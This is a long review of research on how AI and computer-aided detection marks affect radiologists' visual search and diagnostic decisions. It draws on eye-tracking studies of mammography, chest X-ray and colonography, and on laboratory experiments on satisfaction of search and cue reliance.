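The results suggested splitting the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 50%. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers recalled the 45 easier cancers 1.6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. The six most skilled readers recalled the 15 harder cancers 14.5 percentage points less often (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90.

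Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant loss among the best readers on cancers without a correct mark, but with 15 such cancers and six readers, they could easily have missed a real loss. These readers' largest estimated loss, about 43 points with a wide margin of error, was on cancers the software had marked correctly. That is hard to explain by overreliance on the software, even though it had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 harder cancers. The 2008 analysis also suggested that the best readers did worse on some correctly marked lesions. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that these readers may have seen so many false marks that a mark on a faint lesion made them less suspicious of it.

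The result could also be a statistical artefact. The researchers identified the best readers by their unaided readings, and some of them may have done well by luck. Their scores would then have dropped on another reading, with or without the software. This is plausible because readers in the trial changed their recall decision between the two readings about 28% of the time. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated in the unaided readings, but the p-value was 0.08, which isn't strong evidence that there was no correlation. The 2008 analysis is a better answer, because it measured skill across both readings to avoid this problem and still suggested a loss among the best readers.

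Povyakalo and colleagues also chose their two dividing lines after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate differences between groups, and they call their analysis exploratory. The analysis is good evidence that the average hid opposite effects, but weaker evidence that skilled readers in particular should avoid the software. It also shows that the software missed most of the cancers that most readers missed, which limits how many cancers readers and software can find together.

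### Did readers overlook the cancers or dismiss them?

By 2013, researchers had shown that the same readers could do worse on the same unmarked lesions when they used CAD, but they had not shown why. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues had suggested that readers might search less carefully, dismiss lesions they had already noticed, or both.

Readers in the trial drew unmarked lesions on the form's diagram 4.7 points less often at any level of suspicion, a fall at least as large as the 3.7 points for suspicious ratings. This suggests that they overlooked some lesions, because if they had noticed them as often as before and only taken them less seriously, they might have kept drawing them with a low rating. But the instructions were to record spots that looked like cancer or needed further investigation, so a reader who examined a lesion and dismissed it could also have left it off the form.

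In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues combined their experiments with observations of readers at work. An observer can see a reader pick up the printout, but not where on the film she is looking. An eye tracker could have separated search errors from decision errors and shown whether readers followed the instruction to study the films before looking at the marks.

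## What do radiologists' eyes do when AI marks are on the mammogram?

Two research groups have recorded the eye movements of screening radiologists reading the same mammograms with and without AI marks, which studies of older software did not do. Gommers and colleagues studied Dutch radiologists, Taib and colleagues studied readers from the British screening programme, and each group used a current commercial program. The Dutch readers did better with the software, but the British readers missed about twice as many of the cancers it left unmarked as they did without it. In both studies, readers searched slightly less when the software was on, but how much this contributed to either result is unclear.

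### A narrower search and better results

In the Dutch study, 12 radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The program, Transpara, put each examination into a risk category from low to very high. Marks on individual regions appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button.

With the software, the radiologists' area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Given a random pair of one healthy woman and one woman with cancer, they rated the healthy woman as more suspicious about 3% of the time, down from about 7%. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, or about four more cancers per radiologist out of 75, and specificity rose from 89.0% to 91.1%, but both changes could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.46). A gain can be clearer in the AUC because it uses the whole scale of ratings, while sensitivity and specificity depend only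 on whether the radiologist recalled the woman.

With the software, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. The radiologists looked at the region of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but took about as long over each examination (30.8 seconds with the software and 29.4 without).

The radiologists did not find the cancer any faster with the software, though. Their eyes first landed on it after 3.8 seconds with the software and 3.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Mammography Study*, a report for the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, Hall (2025) quotes the researchers, who think the radiologists began with their usual search, keeping the risk category in mind, and turned to the marked regions only after clicking the button. If so, the software probably helped them more with judging cancers than with finding them.

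The radiologists also read faster when the program rated an examination as low risk and more slowly when it rated one as medium-high. Gommers said in the RSNA press release that a low score "likely reassured radiologists". This saves time when the score is right, but a woman with cancer also gets a shorter reading if her score is low.

Gommers and colleagues sorted the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, and found no significant difference in the mix with and without the software. This is weak evidence that the mix stayed the same, because there were few misses per radiologist. The radiologists missed 165 cancers in 900 readings without the software and 115 with it, or about 14 and 10 each. Some of the misses with the software were probably cancers it had marked, and those can't show how radiologists treat unmarked cancers.

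### Cancers the program had missed

The ten British readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read their 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with marks from Lunit, another commercial program. Forty of the women had cancer, which the program had missed in 14 cases. The other 20 were healthy, and the program had falsely marked 14 of them and correctly cleared 6.

For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI (10 cancers found) to 39% with it (5 or 6 found).

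On the same cases, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). The researchers conclude that readers searched with less effort when the program failed to mark the right place, and so left cancers undetected. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" behind the loss.

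On the 14 healthy women with false marks, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, or from 3 women correctly cleared to 5 or 6. The program showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that already worried them, even though a false mark would be expected to make them more likely to recall a woman. On the healthy woman's mammogram with scores of 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot when they read without AI. According to AuntMinnie, only two did so when they could see the program's marks.

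### How the same search can help on average and hurt on unmarked cancers

The Dutch and British results are compatible, because an average gain can include a loss on unmarked cancers. For example, if a program marked 90 of 100 cancers, a radiologist might find 9 more of those 90 with its help but 3 fewer of the 10 unmarked ones, which is about the British loss. She would still find 6 more cancers in total, close to the Dutch rise of 5.5 points.

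If a radiologist searches the unmarked parts of the breast less, she has more time to judge the marked spot, and she loses nothing when the program has marked the only cancer. But when the program has missed the cancer, it lies in the part she now searches less. She can't tell these two situations apart while she is reading, so she will tend to search the same way in both.

If marks raise a radiologist's sensitivity by 10 percentage points for marked cancers and lower it by 32 points for unmarked ones, she finds more cancers overall as long as the program leaves fewer than about 24% of them unmarked. The British set was designed so that 35% were unmarked.

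The Dutch set probably contained few cancers that radiologists would have missed by trusting the program. Jeremy Wolfe, who co-wrote several of the search experiments described earlier, wrote an editorial to accompany the study. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes his observation that the program alone did better than the radiologists who used it. The program could have flagged every cancer in the set at a threshold that also flagged half of the healthy women. The readers, he wrote, "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation".

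That advice is sound for mammograms the program gets right. The British readers apparently would have done better to trust their program less, at least on the 14 cancers it missed. But a radiologist has to decide how much to trust the program before she knows whether it is right about the mammogram she is reading.

Gommers accepts that overreliance could lead to missed cancers, but she considers the risk relatively low because programs have matched radiologists in multiple studies. Her argument accounts for how often a program misses a cancer but not for how much worse readers do when that happens, and the harm depends on both.

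### Can one fewer fixation explain the loss?

The drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second is about 6%, or roughly one fewer fixation every half minute. A simple model can estimate how many more cancers readers could miss as a result. Suppose fixations land at random, and a reader finds a cancer whenever at least one lands close enough. Without AI, readers missed 29% of these cancers. With 6% fewer fixations, they would miss 0.29 to the power of 0.94, or about 31%, so sensitivity would fall from 71% to 69%. For sensitivity to fall to 39%, readers would have to make about 60% fewer fixations.

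Radiologists may also have spent less time on these mammograms. With AI, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Some of this gap must come from differences between the cases and from time spent checking the marks. But even if the absence of marks had shortened reading by the full 9 seconds, and radiologists had made fewer fixations per second, the model would predict a sensitivity of about 57%.

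Real search isn't random, and the fixations that readers no longer made could have been the important ones. Misplaced marks could also have drawn readers' eyes away from the cancers, as in the experiment with Ts and Ls. The number of fixations per second doesn't show where readers looked.

The rate of 0.47 fixations per second is also puzzlingly low, because the eyes usually make about three. At a little over half a second each, those fixations account for only about a quarter of the reading time. The count probably includes only long fixations, or only those on part of the screen. A small change in such a count could accompany a larger change in the whole search, or almost none.

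The average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds in one group of cases when readers had AI, but reports disagree about which group. AuntMinnie reports that it was the cancers the program had missed, and Pesapane likewise writes that readers dwelled for less time on the cases with cancer. According to the researchers' abstract, it was the healthy women with false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, agrees with the abstract and quotes the researchers describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. The researchers' own version is the one to trust, so the shorter fixations occurred on cases where the readers' verdicts improved and can't help explain the missed cancers.

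A change in how readers judged what they saw would more easily explain a 32-point loss. Without AI, the median reader recalled 71% of the women whose cancers the program had missed and 79% of the healthy women it had falsely marked. The healthy women's mammograms evidently looked suspicious to readers too. With AI, these figures fell to 39% and 61%. Readers recalled fewer women in both groups, as they would if they had started to require more evidence before recalling a woman.

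The calculation used for the older British study can also separate strictness from ability here. If readers had only become stricter, clearing 39% of the healthy women instead of 21%, they would still have recalled about 51% of the women with cancer. By this estimate, about 20 points of the 32-point drop come from a stricter criterion and about 12 from a weaker ability to tell these cancers from healthy tissue.

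This split is rough because it treats the medians of ten readers as one reader's results and assumes that readers applied the same standard to mammograms with and without marks. If they cleared the healthy women because the marks had low scores, we can't infer from the rise in specificity how they judged mammograms with unmarked cancers.

In another mammography experiment, researchers manipulated the program's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the rate of biased decisions among junior readers was 41.7%. It fell to 20.0% when readers also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays meant to show which parts of the image influenced the program. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced readers made a biased decision in about one in six of the manipulated cases. Wrong advice can therefore change a radiologist's verdict, and some of the British loss may well have happened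 after the reader's eyes had reached the cancer.

### Reading order and the choice of cases

Every British reader examined the mammograms first without AI and then with it, so any change caused by doing the same task twice would look like an effect of the software.

Matsumoto and colleagues used the opposite order. Three radiologists read chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, then read them again without the boxes at least two weeks later. On the 96 X-rays with a correctly marked nodule or mass, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The researchers' interpretation is that the boxes help radiologists find a nodule quickly and then check it thoroughly.

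This looks like the reverse of the gaze results on mammograms, and it may reflect a real difference between chest X-rays and mammograms. But the British and Japanese readers both searched less in the second session. People may hurry when they repeat a task, which could explain part of both results.

Reading the same mammograms twice is a less convincing explanation for the missed cancers, because readers who remembered a mammogram should, if anything, have been more likely to find the cancer. Readers do change their minds between readings, as they often did in the earlier British trial, but random changes go in both directions. Lucky first scores can't explain the drop either, because Taib and colleagues chose the cases based on the program's mistakes.

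They also report that readers' fixations changed only on cases where the program was wrong, whereas general haste should have affected every case. This argument against haste is weaker than it seems, because a correct mark attracts the eyes and could offset some hurrying, and the program correctly cleared only six healthy women in the set. Readers might also recall fewer women for further tests the second time for reasons unrelated to AI. A group that read the set twice without the software would have shown whether they do.

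The program was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in a clinic. As with Alberdi and colleagues' set, this error rate could have changed the size of the loss but probably didn't cause it. Readers who noticed the mistakes may have trusted the program less, which would make the loss smaller than in practice. The readers also had limited experience with AI.

In one of the two editorials on the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worries that readers who have grown used to a good program might not notice if it got worse after an update to its software or to the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its program on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients. In the other editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, two radiologists in Boston, call for research on how readers behave as they gain experience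 with AI in everyday work.

Both test sets also contained far more cancer than screening does: half of the women in the Dutch study had cancer, as did two thirds in the British one. Wolfe wonders whether the Dutch radiologists behaved as if cancer were much more common than it is in screening. If they did, their gaze in an ordinary screening session could look quite different, so he wants researchers to repeat the Dutch comparison with a realistic share of cancers. He has also suggested that AI might be more useful if it removed some mammograms from the radiologist's list, but cancer would still be rare among the rest. If 0.4% of screened women have cancer and the software removes half of the women, all of them cancer-free, only 0.8% of those who remain have cancer.

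Taib and colleagues tested only one product. They advise manufacturers to choose thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked, since readers can dismiss false marks, but also to avoid adding marks, since readers took longer over cases with more marks. Adjusting the threshold of an existing program cannot achieve both.

Even with AI, the median reader recalled 8 or 9 of the 14 healthy women whom the program had falsely marked. Readers did better on these cases than they had alone, but still not well. The idea that readers can dismiss false marks therefore also needs a qualification, although Hall lists it among his main lessons from the study and Clauser credits experienced readers with good judgement on such marks.

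### Marks in the colon

In CT colonography, a computer turns a CT scan into a three-dimensional view of the inside of the colon, and the reader watches a virtual camera fly through it. Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, made 15 videos of these fly-throughs, each with one polyp, and prepared a version of each with a CAD mark and a version without. Forty-two readers, 17 of them experienced, watched the videos while a device tracked their eyes.

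Readers' eyes settled on the polyp after a median of 0.48 seconds with the mark and 0.58 seconds without it. Readers correctly identified 87% of polyps with the marks, up from 74% without them. The marks generally affected inexperienced readers' gaze more and held their attention longer. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that readers also spent more time interpreting the scans with the software.

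The researchers warn that readers might neglect the unmarked surface of the colon. Their experiment doesn't measure the effect of such neglect, because each recording had a single polyp, which readers saw either with a mark or without the software. Measuring the effect would require a recording in which readers expect marks but a polyp has none.

Still, the marks clearly drew the eyes, whereas the Dutch study found no such effect on the first look at a cancer. Timing is the most likely reason for the difference. The colon marks appeared during the search, as did the boxes on the chest X-rays, where the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner. The Dutch radiologists saw the marks only when they asked for them.

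### Two experiments with chest X-rays

An AI can change how radiologists look at an image without marking any location. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight readers, from medical students to radiologists in training, reported on 35 chest X-rays of intensive care patients in three ways. They wrote a report in their own words, filled in a template with a fixed list of findings, or corrected a template that an AI had filled in.

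The average time per X-ray was 88 seconds for the written report, 37 for the blank template and 25 for the template filled in by AI. In the same order, the number of eye movements on the X-ray was 205, 123 and 97, and accuracy was 0.58, 0.60 and 0.71. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a panel of six radiologists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Eye movements halved, mostly because of the template rather than the AI. None of the gaze measures differed significantly between the blank template and the one filled in by AI. The AI improved accuracy without clearly changing how readers looked at the image, which again suggests that it mainly affected their judgement. The AI alone scored 0.81, so readers must have overruled it in some cases where it was right. The published averages don't separate out the X-rays the AI got wrong, so we can't tell from them what happened when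 it wrongly entered "none" for a finding.

Matsumoto and colleagues' results allow such a comparison, although their main gaze analysis covers only correctly marked nodules. The researchers left 24 nodules and masses without a box and told the readers that the software had 80% sensitivity and specificity. The table gives each radiologist's number of correct answers, which you can calculate from the published percentages.

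| | Marked lesions found, of 96 | Unmarked lesions found, of 24 | Healthy X-rays cleared, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1, without boxes | 67 | 14 | 57 |
| Radiologist 1, with boxes | 80 | 17 | 46 |
| Radiologist 2, without boxes | 79 | 16 | 38 |
| Radiologist 2, with boxes | 95 | 2 | 49 |
| Radiologist 3, without boxes | 61 | 11 | 58 |
| Radiologist 3, with boxes | 82 | 13 | 52 |

With the boxes, radiologists 1 and 3 found slightly more of the unmarked lesions and also called more of the healthy X-rays abnormal. They seem to have been more willing to report abnormalities in general, perhaps because of the boxes or because the session with boxes came first.

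Radiologist 2 found 16 of the unmarked lesions without the boxes and only 2 with them. With the boxes, this reader's verdicts matched them on 95% of all the X-rays. Sensitivity rose from 79% to 81% and specificity from 63% to 82%, which would look like progress in a summary. The final figures were almost exactly what the researchers had said the software could achieve.

Radiologist 2, who relied most on the software, was also the fastest. When all three radiologists had the boxes, Radiologist 2 took a median of about 5 seconds per correctly marked X-ray, while the others took 13 to 15. On those X-rays, Radiologist 2's gaze covered slightly more of the lungs with the boxes than without them (53% versus 47%). So this radiologist didn't generally search less of the lungs when the boxes were shown, but may have searched differently on X-rays where a lesion had no box.

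## Is a missed unmarked lesion a case of satisfaction of search?

Radiologists are more likely to miss a lesion when the same image contains another one. They noticed this in the 1960s and called it satisfaction of search, on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. An AI mark might have the same effect if readers treat it like something they found themselves. The comparison works best when the software has marked one lesion and left a second one unmarked. It works less well when the only mark is on healthy tissue, and it can't explain misses on images with no marks.

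### Adding a nodule to a chest X-ray

A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, traces the idea of satisfaction of search to papers by Tuddenham in 1961 and 1963 and by Smith in 1967. Researchers didn't test it in a controlled experiment until about 1990. Comparing images with one lesion to images with two would have shown little about the effect, because the images would also have differed in other ways.

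Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, avoided this problem by using two versions of the same chest X-ray. One contained only the patient's own abnormality, which they called the native lesion, and the other also contained a simulated lung nodule. Readers were substantially worse at detecting the native lesions when the nodule was there.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed radiologists reading X-rays to test whether they stopped searching after finding one abnormality. If they had, they should have spent less time on X-rays with two abnormalities, because they would have found the first one sooner. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a 2021 review by Stephen Adamo and colleagues, the radiologists spent just as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one.

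Samuel, Kundel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of satisfaction of search*, recorded radiologists' eye movements and found shorter readings when there were several abnormalities. But they allowed only 30 seconds per X-ray, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so the difference is hard to interpret. More importantly, the radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Recognition errors, or misses after a brief look, rose by 20% when there was more than one abnormality.

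Berbaum's group then measured gaze time in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998). Twenty radiologists read ten chest X-rays, nine of which had native abnormalities, with and without a simulated nodule. They looked almost as long at native abnormalities they missed when the nodule was present (9.4 seconds) as at those they reported when it was absent (9.5 seconds).

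Under Kundel's 480-millisecond rule, a miss after several seconds of looking is a decision error, but that may be wrong here. In another experiment, radiologists described their search aloud, so researchers could tell which abnormalities they had consciously considered. By this measure, fewer misses came from dismissing an abnormality and more from failing to recognise it. Talking also reduced the satisfaction of search effect, perhaps because it made the radiologists more deliberate.

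### A stricter reader

In the early experiments, the added nodule made readers worse at telling X-rays with a native abnormality from those without. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015), and the nodule no longer affected this ability (p = 0.93). Instead, it made readers' decision criterion stricter, so they were more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p < 0.001), although they spent as long on the X-rays as before.

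Berbaum and colleagues also reanalysed the early experiments and found the same shift in the criterion, along with the loss of accuracy they had already reported. They don't know why the loss of accuracy had disappeared by 2015, but suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible.

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, tested 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. Each read 64 chest images with and without a nodule. The nodule reduced both correct reports and false alarms, as a stricter criterion would. Fatigue reduced correct reports more than false alarms.

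When cancers were unmarked, readers in both British mammography studies seemed to become stricter about what they called cancer and less able to tell it from healthy tissue. Berbaum and colleagues found the same combination in their early experiments on satisfaction of search. The similarity isn't strong evidence of a common cause, though, because many things make people stricter, including the rarity of what they are looking for.

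### Three explanations and a new name

Researchers have three main explanations for why finding one target makes people miss another. The oldest is that people stop searching early. Volunteers who look for Ts among Ls rarely stop as soon as they find the first T, which is evidence against this explanation. But people who search for less time after finding the first target are more likely to miss the second, even after accounting for how well each person sustains attention. People who expect a second target also search longer. Early stopping may therefore explain some of the misses.

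Berbaum also proposed that finding one target prepares a person to look for more of the same kind, an effect he called perceptual set. Radiologists missed fewer additional fractures when both fractures were minor than when one was major and the other minor. In a simulated baggage search with nearly a hundred kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when the second resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical ones, so similarity can't fully explain the misses either.

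The third explanation is that the first find takes up attention and working memory, the small store of information a person keeps in mind. People find more second targets if the first one disappears from the screen after they report it. They are also more likely to miss a target they look at within 200 to 500 milliseconds of looking at the first, as if they were still busy with the first one. Clutter around a target doesn't hurt detection when that target is the only one, but it does when people have already found another.

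In their review, Adamo and colleagues conclude that each explanation has support but none accounts for everything. They propose a combined theory in which the first target becomes the pattern a person searches for. Holding this pattern in working memory takes up capacity and favours similar targets, but the effect fades as the search goes on. They acknowledge that the theory is largely untested.

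Psychologists have renamed the effect "subsequent search misses". *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of research on how people read medical images, explains that the old name assumes that people stop searching early, which Berbaum's timing experiment had contradicted. The new name doesn't favour any theory. *Great expectations*, a study of how instructions affect search, also says the name changed because several mechanisms are at work. The new name still assumes that the person has already found something.

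### The target people find second is usually the harder one

The size of the satisfaction-of-search effect depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Early laboratory studies compared how often people found a faint target when it was the only target with how often they found it after finding an obvious one. This comparison exaggerates the effect because it leaves out the trials in which the faint target happened to be easy to spot and people found it first.

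Suppose a display contains an obvious target that people find 90% of the time and a faint one that they find 60% of the time, and that finding one has no effect on finding the other. People find both in 54% of displays and only the obvious one in 36%. If they find the obvious one first in 80% of the displays where they find both, they find the faint one second in 43.2% of all displays. The detection rate for the faint target after the obvious one is then 43.2 / (43.2 + 36), or about 55%. It is five points below 60% only because the calculation leaves out the displays where people found the faint target first.

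Researchers can correct for this by comparing the observed rate with the rate they would expect if the two finds were independent. In one dataset, this correction reduced the effect from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95, which was still statistically significant.

Comparisons of marked with unmarked lesions have a similar bias. Berbaum's design, like those of the better AI studies, avoids it by comparing the same lesion under two conditions.

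### When the software marks one lesion and misses another

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article about AI in breast imaging, gives an example that closely resembles satisfaction of search. An earlier ultrasound has shown a suspicious lesion in a woman's left breast. The AI marks the lesion on her mammogram with a high risk score, and the radiologist agrees. Satisfied that this is the main finding, the radiologist stops searching and misses a small cluster of suspicious calcifications in the right breast.

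All three explanations could apply to this case. The radiologist may have stopped early, she may have been looking for another mass instead of calcifications, or the first lesion may still have occupied her attention. The mark contributed by making her more certain about the first lesion, but she could have missed the second one the same way without AI.

In 2007, Berbaum's group tested whether marks could reduce satisfaction of search. Sixteen readers examined 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. About half of the X-rays had native abnormalities of various kinds. A simulated CAD program marked every added nodule and made no false marks. The group told readers to accept or reject each mark and then describe anything else that looked abnormal.

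The marks worked as intended, and readers reported more nodules than in an earlier experiment without marks (49 against 43). But the area under the curve for native abnormalities fell from 0.68 without the nodule to 0.65 with it, a drop not significantly different from the one in the earlier work (p = 0.52). Readers also seemed to demand more evidence before reporting a native abnormality than in the experiments without marks, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The researchers suggest that readers may have searched less for these abnormalities.

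A correct mark therefore did not protect the second lesion from being missed, but it didn't clearly make a miss more likely than finding the nodule without help did. The question is still open, because a study cited in Adamo and colleagues' review had a different result. The comparison between marks and no marks is also fairly weak because it relies on separate experiments.

The 2007 experiment is a good test of whether a marked lesion distracts readers from another one, but it doesn't test whether they take the lack of a mark as reassurance, an effect that matters with current software. The program marked only nodules, so the absence of a mark on another kind of abnormality gave readers no reason to think the area was healthy. A mammography program is supposed to mark every cancer, so an unmarked area looks safer.

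### When something stands out but is not a lesion

If a reader rejects a mark on healthy tissue and then misses a cancer elsewhere, satisfaction of search in its original sense can't explain the miss, because she hadn't found anything. But other research suggests that an eye-catching object can disrupt a search even if it isn't a target.

One example comes from contrast material, which makes some structures stand out on an X-ray. *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, by Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, describes how readers report abnormalities outside the intestine less often in contrast examinations, although these abnormalities are visible without contrast. Researchers who found a similar result in an earlier study speculated that the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image.

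Jeff Moher, a psychologist at Connecticut College, studied the effect of such distractions in 2020. Volunteers decided whether a vertical blue line, the target, was present among tilted blue lines. In half of the displays, one of the tilted lines was large and red and appeared a tenth of a second after the others. *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* (Becker, Moher and colleagues, 2025) reports that this line raised the share of missed targets from 8.8% to 12.6% and shortened the time people took to decide that there was no target from 1.45 to 1.38 seconds. Moher concluded that the red line had caused people to end their searches early.

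The effect is fairly robust. *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* reports that it changed but did not disappear when researchers told people to focus on speed or on accuracy. Lawrence, Paas and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed onsets are not necessary for generating distractor quitting thresholds effects*, found it even when the distractor appeared at the same time as everything else. But it disappeared in experiments where the distractor was no larger than the other lines or appeared in only 10% of the displays.

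Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and analysed data from 40 participants. Participants avoided looking at the red line, which the researchers had expected to attract their eyes. Participants looked at it in only 13% of displays, compared with 30% for an ordinary tilted line picked at random.

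They still missed 6.5% of targets with the red line present and 4.2% without it. When there was no target, they covered about 6% less of the display with the red line present. Both search errors and decision errors increased. Some of the lost coverage was harmless, because people were not looking at an object they knew wasn't the target. But they also fixated less often in the gaps between lines, where they might have taken in several lines at once. The researchers think that ignoring the red line may have used up working memory and so made the search less efficient. If so, a mark could interfere even when a radiologist ignores it.

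However, some distractors lengthen a search. In two experiments, Becker and colleagues found that people took longer to decide that there was no target when the large red line was vertical, like the target. People also missed fewer targets in the first experiment, but not in the second. Peng, He and colleagues (2025), in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target*, also found that people quit later when the distractor resembled the target.

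Becker and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to answer "present" or "absent". A conspicuous tilted line provides a burst of evidence for "absent", and a vertical one for "present". On this account, the distractor in Moher's experiment may have sooner brought people to their usual standard for ending a search, without their lowering that standard.

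AI marks don't fit neatly into either group. A circle looks nothing like a cancer, but the tissue inside it usually does, which is why the program marked it. A false mark on worrying tissue might lead a radiologist to recall a healthy woman, while a false mark that is easy to dismiss might encourage the radiologist to call the whole mammogram normal. We can't tell from the experiments with lines which is more common in practice.

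### Does the mark have to be useful?

The red line in Moher's experiment never helped anyone, whereas people have good reason to look at an AI mark. Moher, Anna Delos Reyes and Trafton Drew tested this difference in 2024 in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. They used a red ring as a cue and randomly assigned 163 people, most recruited online, to one of three groups. All three groups looked for a T among Ls in visual noise, and a third of the displays contained a T.

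One group never saw a ring. For the other two, a ring appeared in every display with a T and in half of those without one. When there was a T, the ring surrounded it 75% of the time in the reliable group and 25% of the time in the unreliable group. Otherwise, it surrounded an L. The researchers told people that the ring would sometimes mark the target but did not say how often.

| | No ring | Unreliable ring | Reliable ring |
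|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the ring was on the T | 63% (no ring shown) | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the ring was on an L | 63% (no ring shown) | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "no T" when the ring was on an L | 4.4 seconds (no ring shown) | 4.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Time to answer "no T" in displays without a ring | 4.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

People found 78% of all Ts with the reliable ring, compared with 63% without a ring. But when the reliable ring was in the wrong place, they did far worse than people without a ring. The unreliable ring did not have this effect, although people clearly used it, since they found many more Ts when it was on the right letter.

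So a cue that people have reason to follow makes them quit early only if they also trust it. The red line in the earlier result, by contrast, shortened searches although it was never useful. The researchers suggest that the red line may have disturbed attention automatically, while people who saw the ring made a partly strategic choice about how long to keep looking.

That choice was reasonable. Of every 300 displays in the reliable group, 125 had a ring around an L, and only 25 of those also contained a T. Once a person had checked the ring and seen an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was therefore only 20%, down from a 33% chance of a T in the display before she looked. In the unreliable group, the figure was 75 out of 175, or 43%. After a wrong mark, people therefore had reason to give up sooner in the reliable group and to keep looking in the unreliable group. They were partly aware of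 this difference. When asked how likely a target was to be elsewhere if the ring was on the wrong letter, the reliable group said 23% on average and the unreliable group 37%.

The timing results also show that much of the early quitting didn't depend on seeing a ring. When a display had neither a ring nor a T, the reliable group answered about 0.85 seconds sooner than people who never saw rings. When a ring surrounded an L, they answered about 1.2 seconds sooner. Roughly three quarters of the time saved therefore seems to have come from general trust in the aid, and the rest from the ring itself.

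It is less clear that radiologists quit early for the same reasons. The radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study did not finish sooner with marks. Neither did the volunteers in the earlier experiment with Ts and Ls, although they found fewer unmarked targets. Early quitting is therefore a possible cause of these misses, but people can miss more without quitting early.

### Narrowed attention

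A reader can also spend as long as usual on an image but attend to less of it. Researchers call this attentional narrowing. She may look at fewer places, or take in less around each place she looks.

In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) show how strongly markings can direct the eyes. Twenty students looked for a T among 24 letters on a noisy background. They saw each display twice, once with a yellow box around every letter and once without. The boxes showed where the letters were, but not which one was the T.

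The boxes reduced misses only when the T was so faint that it was about as bright as the background. When students missed a faint T despite the boxes, they had usually looked close to it, which suggests that they didn't recognise it. When they missed one without the boxes, they had often skipped the area. Li and colleagues conclude that the boxes helped mainly by drawing students' eyes to places they would otherwise have missed. Students also paused for less time on each spot with the boxes, so they may have processed the letters slightly better too.

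An earlier version of the experiment suggests that the boxes mainly reduce systematic misses, in which something about the display leads the same person to overlook the target every time. Other misses are random, so the person may find the target on a second try. If all misses were random and a person missed 20% of targets each time, she would miss only 4% of them twice. Researchers can therefore estimate how many misses are systematic from how many are repeated.

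Detection AI gives the same help to only some parts of an image. A radiologist looks at a marked lesion that she would otherwise have skipped every time, but she still skips a faint unmarked one. That alone leaves her no worse off than without the software. She does worse only if the marks also make her look less at the unmarked areas. Li and colleagues couldn't test this because they boxed every letter.

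The second form of narrowing, a shrinking field of view, is harder to measure. Adamo and colleagues' review cites evidence that people take in less from the edges of their vision while a target they have already found occupies their working memory. A radiologist thinking about a marked spot could likewise look near a cancer without noticing it. An eye tracker wouldn't reveal this, because coverage is calculated using a fixed field of view. A shrinking field might help explain why small changes in coverage sometimes accompany large losses in detection, but the studies of marks described so far did not measure the field of view directly.

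### When there is nothing on the screen

Each of these explanations needs a lesion that the reader has found or an object that has caught her attention. If an image has no marks and its only lesion is the one she misses, it has neither, so these explanations cannot account for the 25-point loss that Alberdi and colleagues found on such mammograms.

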